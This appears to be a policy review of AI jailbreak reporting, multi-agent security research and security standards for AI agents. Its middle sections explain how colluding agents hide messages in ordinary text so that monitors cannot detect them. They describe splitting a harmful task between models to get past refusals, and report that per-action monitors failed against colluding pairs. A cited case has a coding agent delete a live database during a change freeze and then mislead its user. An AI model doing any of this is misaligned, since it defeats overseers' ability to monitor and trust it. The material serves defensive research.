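The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which other considerations can raise but never lower. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, so the scores work roughly like logarithms, and adding them is like multiplying the quantities they stand for. If each point stood for a threefold increase (an invented figure), a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as serious. Multiplying seems appropriate because a powerful jailbreak that no attacker can obtain does little harm. A logarithm cannot represent zero harm, so the scale needs a separate rule, which stops the scoring at CJS-0 if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools.

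Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this rule the Amazon finding would presumably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic helped write the scale, and it benefits if its own worst episode is rated zero. Still, an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that does what a free tool already does, and Amazon is one of the partners in the draft.

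Counting other companies' models as "existing tools" is a weak point. If two companies sell equally capable models with equally poor safeguards, each could answer a report by pointing to the other's model. Both jailbreaks would score low, although the public would be safer if both companies fixed them. The score for obtaining the technique has a similar problem. It falls when a trusted finder keeps quiet, but lowering it assumes that nobody else is about to find the same technique. People have argued about that assumption for software since Rescorla's paper, and there is hardly any data on it for jailbreaks.

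### One report, several recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built and which came out in July 2026, is meant to get reports of AI flaws to every company that needs them. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers had never heard of the ones run by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI therefore requires six fields and offers up to 30, and the answers to early questions determine which later ones appear.

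Longpre and colleagues give a sample report describing a real attack that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2024. A language model picks its next word by scoring every word in its vocabulary. It calculates these many thousands of scores from a much shorter list of numbers, and developers often keep the length of that list secret. OpenAI's interface let customers see some of the scores and raise or lower the scores of chosen words. By doing this repeatedly, the researchers reconstructed complete sets of scores. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to find the length of the shorter list, which was 1,024 for one OpenAI model and 2,048 for another. They also recovered the whole final layer of both models.

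A finder who wants to report this first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last question would stop the report and direct her to the proper authorities. In the sample, the answers are yes, yes and no. The second yes leads to questions about the attacker, who in this case needs only ordinary customer access and wants confidential information. The finder then names the affected system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rates the severity as high, explains how to reproduce the attack and says she plans to publish within 30 days.

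FLARE-AI turns a user's answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. By default it keeps no copy, so there is less data to steal. Users can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a suggested list and have FLARE-AI deliver the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems. The sample report is addressed to OpenAI and to a general database of AI flaws. If a flaw affects several companies, users can also send the report to CERT/CC, in a format that fits CERT/CC's procedures and includes their publication plans. CERT/CC can then coordinate the vendors as it does for software flaws.

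The sample report also shows how an affected developer can be missed. FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the systems the finder names, and the sample names only OpenAI's. The real attack also worked on a Google model, and Google changed its interface after the researchers told it. A finder who had tested only OpenAI's models might never think of Google, so somebody at CERT/CC or OpenAI would have to notice the connection. The designers' own example is also hard to classify, so many ordinary reports probably will be too. The first yes makes it a "real-world incident", although the finder discovered the flaw in a test and the report describes no attack by anyone else.

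Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues revised the parts that confused these testers, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it, but companies remain free to ignore the reports they receive through it, as SpaceXAI was with Barton-Cooper's email.

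### The case for a clearinghouse

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks year-round from anyone who passed an identity check, and grade them on one public scale with help from outside experts. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, finders could publish under their own names and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

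CERT/CC already does some of this for software, and FLARE-AI can send it AI flaws. The independent grade, the bounty and the public figures are new. While this is being set up, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics, narrow their non-disclosure agreements, and make real use of the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among its members.

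A clearinghouse with so many recipients could leak the jailbreaks it is supposed to contain. A hypothetical example shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models. If the finder tells only one, that company fixes it in 20 days and the other three each take 60 days to discover it, for a total of 200 days of exposure. If a clearinghouse tells all four at once and each takes 20 days, the total is 80. Suppose also that a leak at the start would make each of those 80 days ten times as harmful. Using the clearinghouse would still cause less expected harm as long as the chance of a leak is below about 17%.

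That figure depends heavily on whether the companies act. If two of the four ignore the notice and still take 60 days, the total falls only to 160, and the clearinghouse does better only if the chance of a leak is below about 3%. The clearinghouse would be wise to send full details only to companies with a record of fixing reported flaws, and to give the others a general warning until they improve.

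Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also limit what finders publish. Finders would keep the prompts and the harmful answers secret and could describe their work only in general terms. This makes publication safer but gives developers less reason to meet the deadline, because a vague announcement mainly threatens their reputation. Most of the pressure would have to come from the published figures on repair times, which would work best on companies whose customers compare them.

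Google regards a reporting programme as the wrong tool because it thinks these flaws take long-term work to fix. Fable's new classifier is evidence that this isn't true of all of them. But Google may well be right about a model's underlying tendency to comply, and about flaws such as bias, which a filter can't simply block. A clearinghouse could therefore set a deadline for the filter and ask only for progress reports on the rest. Google is also helping to draft the severity scale, so it evidently sees some use in judging jailbreaks one at a time.

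Fear of lawsuits may be the hardest obstacle. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents its models' risks creates a record that could later help prove negligence. A company that accepts this reasoning has an incentive not to reply to reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any large company would, but not that anyone has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

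A clearinghouse would make it much harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a flaw, because the clearinghouse would have graded and dated the report and sent a copy to the government. Companies that take part would therefore have a strong reason to fix reported flaws. But the companies most worried about liability would have a reason to stay out, and theirs may be the models for which reports are most needed. Because the plan relies on developers to join and pay for the bounties, it would probably need either a law requiring them to take part or a promise that courts will not treat receiving a report as an admission of fault.

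## Drawing security researchers into AI safety problems, 2023 to 2026

A clearinghouse can only pass on flaws that somebody has looked for. People who test AI mostly attack one model or agent at a time, because that is what companies sell and bounties pay for. But companies increasingly let agents negotiate, share files and hand work to one another, and some failures appear only when several agents interact. AI safety researchers have therefore tried to change what security researchers study by proposing a new research agenda and recruiting them.

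### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

The main agenda of this kind is multi-agent security, which Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford and others introduced in 2023 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists multi-agent security as one of seven factors that can cause groups of agents to fail. It describes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, as when rival sellers fix prices.

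*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) proposed making multi-agent security a separate field. It would cover agents that exchange messages and agents that only change something they share, such as a database or a market. It would also study defences and how much they reduce performance.

Their central claim is that security is "non-compositional": individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but tended to refuse, while a jailbroken Llama 2 complied but wasn't capable enough. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, so a test of Claude alone would have found little. When the researchers gave the difficult, harmless-looking parts to Claude and the openly harmful parts to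 Llama, they succeeded 43% of the time.

Testing every combination of agents isn't practical either. Twenty agents need 20 individual tests, but they form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, and each group can communicate in many ways.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort the threats into ten overlapping classes.

| Class | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private facts leak or get distorted as agents pass work along |
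| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide secret messages in ordinary text |
| Exploitation | Agents with more data or computing power take advantage of others |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or pool what each has learned |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker divides a harmful task among different models |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or manipulate the systems that monitor them |
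| Cascade attacks | One failure spreads through the network |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Competing agents escalate a dispute or use up a shared resource |
| Physical and embodied attacks | One compromised robot feeds false sensor data to a fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Agents deceive people with personalised messages on a large scale |

Some of these threats would puzzle a security engineer. For example, agents that use up a shared resource may break no security rule, and there may be no attacker. The list also deliberately includes threats that few people have seen in practice, because designers can still change how agents communicate. This is sensible, since a design is harder to fix after everyone has adopted it, but it leaves a funder with little evidence about which class of threat to tackle first. Swarm attacks, at least, have looked less speculative since a group of OpenAI's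 agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Two open problems

Access controls decide who may open a file, but they do not stop an agent that has read the file from revealing its contents indirectly. This can happen without an attack, while every agent is doing its job. In a hypothetical case, a personnel agent reads an employee's medical record and tells a scheduling agent that she is unavailable every second Thursday and should not lift anything. The scheduling agent can now guess that she is having medical treatment, even though it has never opened the record.

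The strictest remedy is noninterference, a computer science rule that changing a secret must not change anything an unauthorised party can see. The scheduling message breaks this rule, but a message that obeyed it would be useless because the rota has to depend on the employee's health. A practical system can therefore only limit the leak.

Differential privacy, one of the tools Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want to build on, limits how much an output can reveal about any one person. It adds randomness to the output so that including or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so a single output reveals little. But over ten separate outputs, ε can add up to 5, and the factor is then about 148, which is hardly any protection. Agents that produce a steady stream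 of summaries could soon reach that point. The method also suits statistics about many people better than a message about one.

The other problem is working out which agent did what. Most companies let an agent use the login of a person or an existing service. If an assistant asks a second agent to tidy a database, and the second agent starts a third that deletes the wrong table, the log may record only that the assistant's owner deleted it. Investigators cannot tell which agent made the mistake, and administrators cannot easily withdraw one agent's permissions without affecting the others.

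Giving every agent its own cryptographic key would be an improvement. Each agent would sign its requests and attach the signed instruction it had received, so an investigator could trace the chain back to a person. This would show who sent each instruction, but not whether a prompt injection had influenced the sender.

Such keys could also help agents that collude. A language model often has several equally good choices for its next word, and it can use the choice to encode a hidden bit. If the agents first encrypt their message with a shared secret, the bits look random, and the best schemes produce text that is statistically identical to ordinary output. A monitor that only reads the text cannot detect the hidden message, however capable the monitor is. Researchers showed in 2004 that agents can agree on the secret covertly if they have access to a public directory of keys.

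Withholding keys from agents would not prevent collusion, because a 2026 scheme cited by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues lets agents agree on a secret without any directory. It would, though, make it easier for defenders to pose as one of the colluding agents. The case for identifying agents still seems stronger, because losing the audit trail affects every company that uses them.

### Testing how agents are arranged

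An agenda like this is more useful to security researchers if they can run experiments on it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents three sets of harmful tasks that were designed for single agents and involved using a web browser, writing malicious code and operating a desktop computer. They compared a single agent with 12 group arrangements, varying the agents' roles, who could talk to whom and what each could remember.

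In a star, a coordinator divides the work and the other agents report only to it. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk directly to one another and all see the overall goal. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the main model in the study, completed a harmful task.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
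| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Across all arrangements and task types, groups did worse than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons. The largest increase in the browser tests came when a coordinator gave instructions to two specialists. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%, while the success rate on harmless tasks rose from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a company that measured only performance would have chosen the more dangerous design.

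Hagag and colleagues think that specialists comply because each receives only a small instruction, such as to click a button, without its purpose. They think the coordinator complies, despite having the full request, because it treats its job as dividing up work. This explanation fits the low figure for the browser mesh, where every agent had access to the goal. It fits the code results less well, since the code mesh still completed twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent. In the code chain, the order of design, coding, review and testing may have made a harmful request look like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents.

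Sharing memory did not reliably reduce harmful completions. They fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the code mesh but rose from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh. The desktop rise was from six to eight tasks out of 44, so it may be chance. Even after one round of corrections to the automated scoring, a check of 10% of the remaining records found discrepancies in 7% of them. Errors on that scale could explain many of the small differences in the study, but not a rise from 10% to 38%.

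The newer models did much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however the agents' roles were divided, and none of the code tasks. Qwen3-VL, which has weaker safeguards, went from 9% to 40% on the browser tasks when it worked as two specialists. Better refusal training may therefore solve much of this problem. But the study tested only a user who asks for something harmful, not an agent working for the attacker, where refusal training offers less protection.

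### Defences that miss collusion

In September 2026 much the same team published a toolkit for testing that case and others, described in *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). They built it on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. An experimenter chooses the arrangement of the agents, their task, the attack, the defence, the order in which the agents act, and the scoring method, and can change one of these while keeping the others fixed. Without a shared toolkit, researchers who invented a defence usually built their own test for it, so no one could compare the results.

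In one test, several agents repaired bugs in the same software project. The attack was either a single compromised agent that tried to insert a vulnerability or a pair of agents that worked together. The team tried four defences:

| Defence | Success of one compromised agent | Success of a colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
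| Guardian that also remembers past actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that reads and summarises untrusted material | 48% | 24% |

The monitor stopped most attacks by a single agent but made no measurable difference to attacks by the colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless when a monitor checks them one at a time. This explanation is convincing for the monitor but less so for the guardian, which keeps a history and did no better. Perhaps a defence has to compare the agents' histories with one another, or limit what any two agents can do together.

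The colluding pairs were harder to stop than the lone agent, but they succeeded less often to begin with. The true success rate for a pair facing the monitor could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, so a modest benefit from the monitor might have gone unnoticed. In a separate test, where agents assigned software jobs to developers, colluding agents gained no advantage, so there was nothing for a defence to prevent.

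The defences had different drawbacks. The separate reading model reduced the share of bugs the agents fixed by about nine percentage points, probably because its summaries left out useful details. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and finished about as much work as before. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but raised the lone attacker's success rate from 12% to 30%.

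All the attacks followed fixed scripts, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defence, so the successes in the table are probably overstated. The failure against collusion is a more robust result, because an attacker who adapts should do at least as well as a scripted one. This failure also gives security researchers a specific problem to solve and a public test for their solutions.

### Who took up the agenda

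Much of this work comes from a small group of researchers. Hagag, Anderson and Schroeder de Witt co-wrote both experimental papers and the current version of the agenda, and Schroeder de Witt also contributed to the Cooperative AI Foundation's report. Hagag and Anderson have been affiliated with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

But some security people have joined. Schroeder de Witt published the first version of the agenda alone in 2025, and the current one has 24 authors, including staff at the software company SAP, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the security company Zenity, as well as members of OWASP, a nonprofit that writes security guidance. Hagag is also affiliated with CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security institute. Several of these people were already working on the security of AI agents, so their participation is better evidence that the agenda appealed to specialists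 than that it brought anyone new into the field.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also reviewed the many lists of threats to agents that others had published since the first version. Microsoft's list has 27 kinds of failure, including "multi-agent jailbreaks", and MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI, now covers agents. But most of the lists still describe attacks on a single agent. Companies that sell agents had their own reasons to study those attacks, so the agenda deserves little credit for that work. It deserves more credit for the work on interactions between agents, because its supporters ran the experiments themselves. If others would have found the gap in defences against collusion a year later, the agenda gave defenders an extra year to work on it.

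### What the experts chose

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked specialists which research a funder should support. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, most of whom had written important papers in the areas covered. Only 53 took part. They rated the areas they knew, from a list of 105, on a scale from 1 to 5.

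An area's importance was how strongly people agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). Its tractability was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

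Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. It was followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and related behaviour, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Multi-agent research did not make the top five, but O'Brien and colleagues say it "consistently ranked highly" and recommend funding multi-agent testbeds within two years. ORBIT is such a testbed, though there is no sign that the survey led to it.

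The exact ranking means little. On average, about five people rated each area, and only three rated the importance of the top one. If one of those three had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 19.8 and it would have ranked third. People also rated their own specialities, which probably raised all the scores. For a funder interested in leverage, a bigger problem is that the survey did not ask whether someone else would do the work anyway.

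Eight areas scored highly for importance but poorly for tractability. Several were ordinary security engineering applied to AI, such as controlling access to models and protecting the supply chain. The respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much there, which suggests these areas need larger budgets and more experienced engineers.

### A shortlist for recruits

*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists five neglected problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who can use dangerous abilities, verifying what computing hardware is doing, getting useful work from AI that nobody fully trusts, and dealing with AI systems that run without permission. Chaver left out red teaming and tests of hacking ability because they already had a fair amount of money and talent.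 If that is right, another team doing direct search on models adds less than one working on a shortlisted problem.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to these five problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. That already exceeds the 25 positions that Open Philanthropy's staff expected within ten years when they called for recruits in 2019, although the two figures cover somewhat different work. The 120 people are also close in number to the 120 to 150 who Chaver estimates are securing code written by AI. The case that the five problems are neglected is stronger when the 120 people are divided among them, since each problem is difficult. Chaver describes the investigation as relatively shallow and the views as personal.

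The plan has three stages. A policy group defines a problem and suggests solutions, a technical group turns them into something usable, and companies adopt it because they want to buy it, a standard includes it or a regulator requires it. Chaver thinks the technical stage is the weakest and most needs mid-career security engineers, people who know AI hardware and infrastructure, and founders of new organisations. Coefficient Giving offers money for career changes and new projects.

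Chaver's example of success is a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. The report described five levels of security, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind referred to it in their safety policies. But Sella Nevo, who worked on the report, was less satisfied in a talk about a year after it came out. Lahav and Nevo said in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies had not dealt adequately with many of the weaknesses the RAND report warned about. The companies may have improved since then, but mentioning the report in a safety policy is clearly weaker evidence of reduced harm than changing how a server is secured.

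Lahav and Nevo, who were themselves recruiting, argued that "you can't be safe if you're not secure", because anyone who steals a model can remove many of its safeguards fairly easily. They also explained why AI companies need people with experience of state hacking. In 1985 a researcher showed publicly that a computer's electromagnetic emissions could reveal information, but governments had already been using such emissions for some 40 years. A company that prepares only for published attacks may therefore be decades behind its most capable opponents.

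The number of recruits needed is small compared with the size of the profession. About five million people work in cybersecurity worldwide. If one in 100,000 of them moved to the shortlist full time, those 50 people would roughly double the present effort.

People who have worked in both fields give several reasons why so few security researchers have moved into AI safety. Security staff spend their days on ransomware, data leaks and compliance, because that is what their employers pay for. Years of exaggerated marketing have made them sceptical of claims about AI. They read different publications and attend different conferences from AI safety researchers, and those who become interested often cannot find a suitable job.

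Some of these obstacles are easy to remove. AI safety groups could speak at security conferences, describe problems in familiar terms and advertise jobs that don't require a background in machine learning research. Free courses would help people whose employers won't pay for training. Regulation could also create demand, since a company that must assess its AI systems will train somebody to do it, though that person may learn only how to complete the assessment. Trainers say that students often finish AI security courses worried about the larger risks. This is encouraging, but people who enrol are probably more open to such concerns than their colleagues.

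Another suggestion was that the AI safety community should become a community of hackers. One respondent welcomed more security experts but objected that making the whole community into hackers would involve many trade-offs, and preferred to encourage people to experiment with the latest AI models. Hiring specialists for particular problems avoids most of those trade-offs, without requiring philosophers and policy researchers to become hackers.

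### Objections to merging the fields

Security teams protect an organisation from people who want to harm it, whereas many AI safety researchers want to protect people from the AI itself. This difference is the most common objection, but it is smaller than it sounds because security teams already plan for employees who betray them. ORBIT's compromised agent is an insider of this kind, and the monitor catches it without having to determine why it misbehaves.

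Whoever repairs the system needs to know where the intent behind an attack came from. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a description of an attacker should record whether the intent came from a person, the agent's training or both. The company can close a criminal's account if the criminal gave the agent its orders, but if training produced the behaviour, the developer has to change the training or restrict what the agent may do.

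The objection is stronger for harms that involve no misbehaving agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents which serve their own users faithfully can still come into conflict if the users' interests differ. Each of those agents could pass a security review. Multi-agent security is meant to cover these conflicts too, but economists and game theorists may have more to offer than security researchers.

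A related worry is that framing AI safety as a security problem directs attention to hostile states. People increasingly use "AI security" to mean preventing China from stealing American models, which has little to do with whether those models are safe to use. Governments may then treat AI as a strategic asset and accept more risk to stay ahead. In the 1990s, some governments called for secret ways into encrypted messages for national security, although criminals could have used the same weaknesses. Lahav and Nevo rely heavily on the threat from states, and Chaver accepts that better security might concentrate power or even provoke a pre-emptive attack.

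Two problems on Chaver's shortlist, managing untrusted AI workers and stopping unauthorised AI systems, are security problems in which the AI is the threat. Chaver thinks people outside AI safety are very unlikely to work on systems that have gone rogue, while companies and governments have obvious reasons to prevent theft. An AI safety funder should therefore give these two problems extra weight, because its money is less likely to replace somebody else's. The protection could work against the less capable systems that come first, even if, as some people argue, a truly superintelligent AI would get past it.

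Publishing this research also risks misuse. Hagag and colleagues released their harmful test tasks and acknowledged that these might help someone produce harmful material, but noted that the original tasks and the agent software were already public. That is a fair answer for the tasks, but the results are new, and an attacker could learn from them that two cooperating agents may get past a monitor that would catch one agent acting alone. No vendor can patch this. Publication still seems justified, because companies can respond before anyone learns to detect collusion, for instance by ensuring that no two agents together have enough access to cause a disaster.

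The risk from recruits depends on how skilled they already are. A course that teaches thousands of beginners to attack AI systems will probably teach a few who misuse the skill. Chaver mainly wants experienced engineers, who could already do damage, so hiring them adds little to the number of capable attackers.

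## Writing AI agents into security standards, 2020 to 2026

Research on how groups of agents fail does little good until the companies that build and buy agents act on it. Many of those companies will follow a security standard because a customer, an auditor or a court expects them to, while few will read a paper about collusion.

### How a voluntary list becomes an obligation

Most security standards start as advice. In 2003, the nonprofit OWASP published a list of the ten worst risks in web applications, and nobody had to use it. The card companies then wrote a security standard that required shops to develop web software according to guidelines such as OWASP's. Without any change in the law, shops that wanted to accept cards had to agree to this by contract, and auditors checked that they complied.

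Security standards sometimes make their way into law. ISO/IEC 29147, the vulnerability disclosure standard, was included in a US act on federal purchasing six years after publication. Courts can also use a voluntary document to judge whether a company took reasonable care. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that courts will use US guidance on AI incidents, published in October 2026, in this way, and that the guidance's definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires.

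A small safety group has its best chance of shaping a standard while the drafters are still asking for comments, when it needs only someone who can write a usable clause before the deadline. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) similarly advised its readers to engage with US work on agents before the standards reach procurement rules and supervisors. Once a hundred banks have copied a list of requirements into their contracts, an outsider would have to persuade each bank separately. A technical group can still have some influence at the audit step, where each requirement needs a test, by offering one, much as FAR.AI did with its Minimal Standard for jailbreaks. A group that comments early may spend its effort on a draft that never becomes binding, since many don't and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will.

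### The security profession's own lists

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that Microsoft and MITRE began in 2020, describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with real cases and possible defences. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. ATLAS imposes no requirements, but security teams use it to check whether each technique would work on their own systems and whether anybody would notice. MITRE still updates it and accepts case studies from outsiders. In late 2025, it added techniques against agents with help from the security company Zenity. Because the entries are organised around an attacker's aims, the catalogue has no natural place for damage an agent does when nobody is attacking it.

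OWASP began a list of security risks for applications built on language models in 2023 and revised it the following year. Prompt injection is first on the list. The item closest to AI safety is "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. The list covers how to build an application around a model, so a developer who addressed every item could still be using a model that deceives its users.

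Soon after that work began, a member of the AI safety community urged alignment researchers to take part, both to contribute their expertise and to learn from people who had been making standards for years. The writer had found no earlier mention of the project in the places where alignment researchers talk to each other, and nobody replied publicly to the appeal.

It is hard to say whether anyone joined. When OWASP (2025) announced a second list, for agents, in December 2025, it credited more than 100 contributors, and its reviewers included people from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Most of the supporters quoted in the announcement work for security companies, and the rest include staff of Amazon, Microsoft and NIST. None of them speaks for an AI safety organisation. Somebody who cares about AI safety may well have contributed while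 working for one of those companies, but the call had no obvious effect. Participation in the other direction is easier to document, since OWASP members later signed the multi-agent agenda.

The agent list nevertheless contains several things that AI safety researchers worry about. It begins with attackers hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and abusing its identity. Later entries cover insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and "rogue agents", which depart from their intended behaviour. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide to the list, gives examples from 2025 both with and without an attacker. In one, a hijacked code contribution sent data-wiping instructions to nearly a million developers through Amazon's coding extension. In another, which involved no attacker, a coding agent deleted a live database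 during a freeze on changes and then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered.

So the security profession came to some of these concerns without much help from AI safety groups, which means anyone who raised them can claim less influence for doing so. Safety groups can still contribute, because OWASP invites outsiders to work on future versions.

### The European baseline

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has gone further towards a formal standard. It issued a technical specification in April 2025, put it through a three-month approval round that autumn, and adopted it on 8 December as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The text grew out of a British public consultation on a code of practice, according to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop*. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* adds that it also draws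 on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the choice of verb matters to an auditor.

| What the organisation does | Status |
|---|---|
| Publishes a clear vulnerability disclosure policy | Required |
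| Creates, tests and maintains an incident plan for its AI systems | Required |
| Gives an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Required |
| Tells the companies running the system about threats the developer can't fix | Required |
| Uses independent security testers | Recommended |
| Builds in ways for people to oversee the system | Recommended |
| Monitors the model's internal states where this helps against threats | Recommended |
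| Helps users and affected outsiders contain an incident | Recommended |

The requirement in the first row would make a real difference if companies complied, since many of the companies Piao and colleagues checked had no reporting channel. But a company could satisfy it with a policy that excludes jailbreaks. The standard doesn't mention AI agents, but its rule on permissions applies to them and is probably the most useful one for limiting what a misbehaving agent can do.

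In the last row, ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by an AI system. Read literally, this excludes an organisation whose computers an agent has broken into, which can't be what the drafters meant. One careful commenter could have caught this mistake during the approval round. In Slovenia, for example, the public enquiry on ETSI's draft was open until 30 November 2025.

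National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow it. Estonia's entry for the standard lists no related EU directive or regulation, so ignoring it breaks no EU law. The standard is more likely to spread through purchasing, because organisations that follow it must investigate outside providers before working with them and should make sure those providers follow it too. ETSI has also written a companion guide to checking compliance, which auditors can use.

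The reference list includes earlier voluntary work, such as MITRE's suggested defences, another OWASP project and the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Nobody has to read these to comply. But drafters look for existing text to cite, so a safety group that publishes a clear document before drafting starts may be cited without attending a meeting.

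### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST's documents can become binding more directly than OWASP's, because federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their own systems, and they buy a lot of software. NIST's AI centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now called CAISSI, and its recent documents use "SI agents" to mean AI agents.

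| NIST's work | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Versions of SP 800-53 for AI systems | Outline for predictive AI only; the versions for single and multiple agents are still proposals |
| Request for information on agent security | Closed on 9 March 2026 |
| Identity and authorisation of agents | Ten principles published on 27 October; practice guide to follow |
| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Published on 16 October; voluntary |
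| Update of the incident response guide, SP 800-61 | Planned |

The request for information was the clearest opening for AI safety groups. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked about prompt injection, poisoned models, and models that harm security without an attacker, for example because they "pursue misaligned objectives". Alignment researchers could therefore respond without first arguing that misalignment belonged in a security document. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* followed in February, with plans to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

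The work on identity has moved fastest. It addresses logs that record only the person whose login an agent used. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under the new principles each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with temporary permissions and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

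More than 600 responses to an earlier paper shaped those principles, so a group that sends one comment shouldn't claim much credit for the result. Drafters will, however, give more weight to a response that contains a good test or a sentence they can copy than to a page of general concern.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* may be the most valuable part of this work, though it is the slowest. It lists systems of several agents as one of five cases to cover. An overlay adapts the compulsory catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system, so agencies could apply it through procedures they already follow. NIST began discussing the plan in August 2025 and, 15 months later, has not published a draft for agents. Anybody can comment on the work in progress through an open Slack channel, which makes the project about as easy to join as standards work gets.

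### How well the frameworks cover threats between agents

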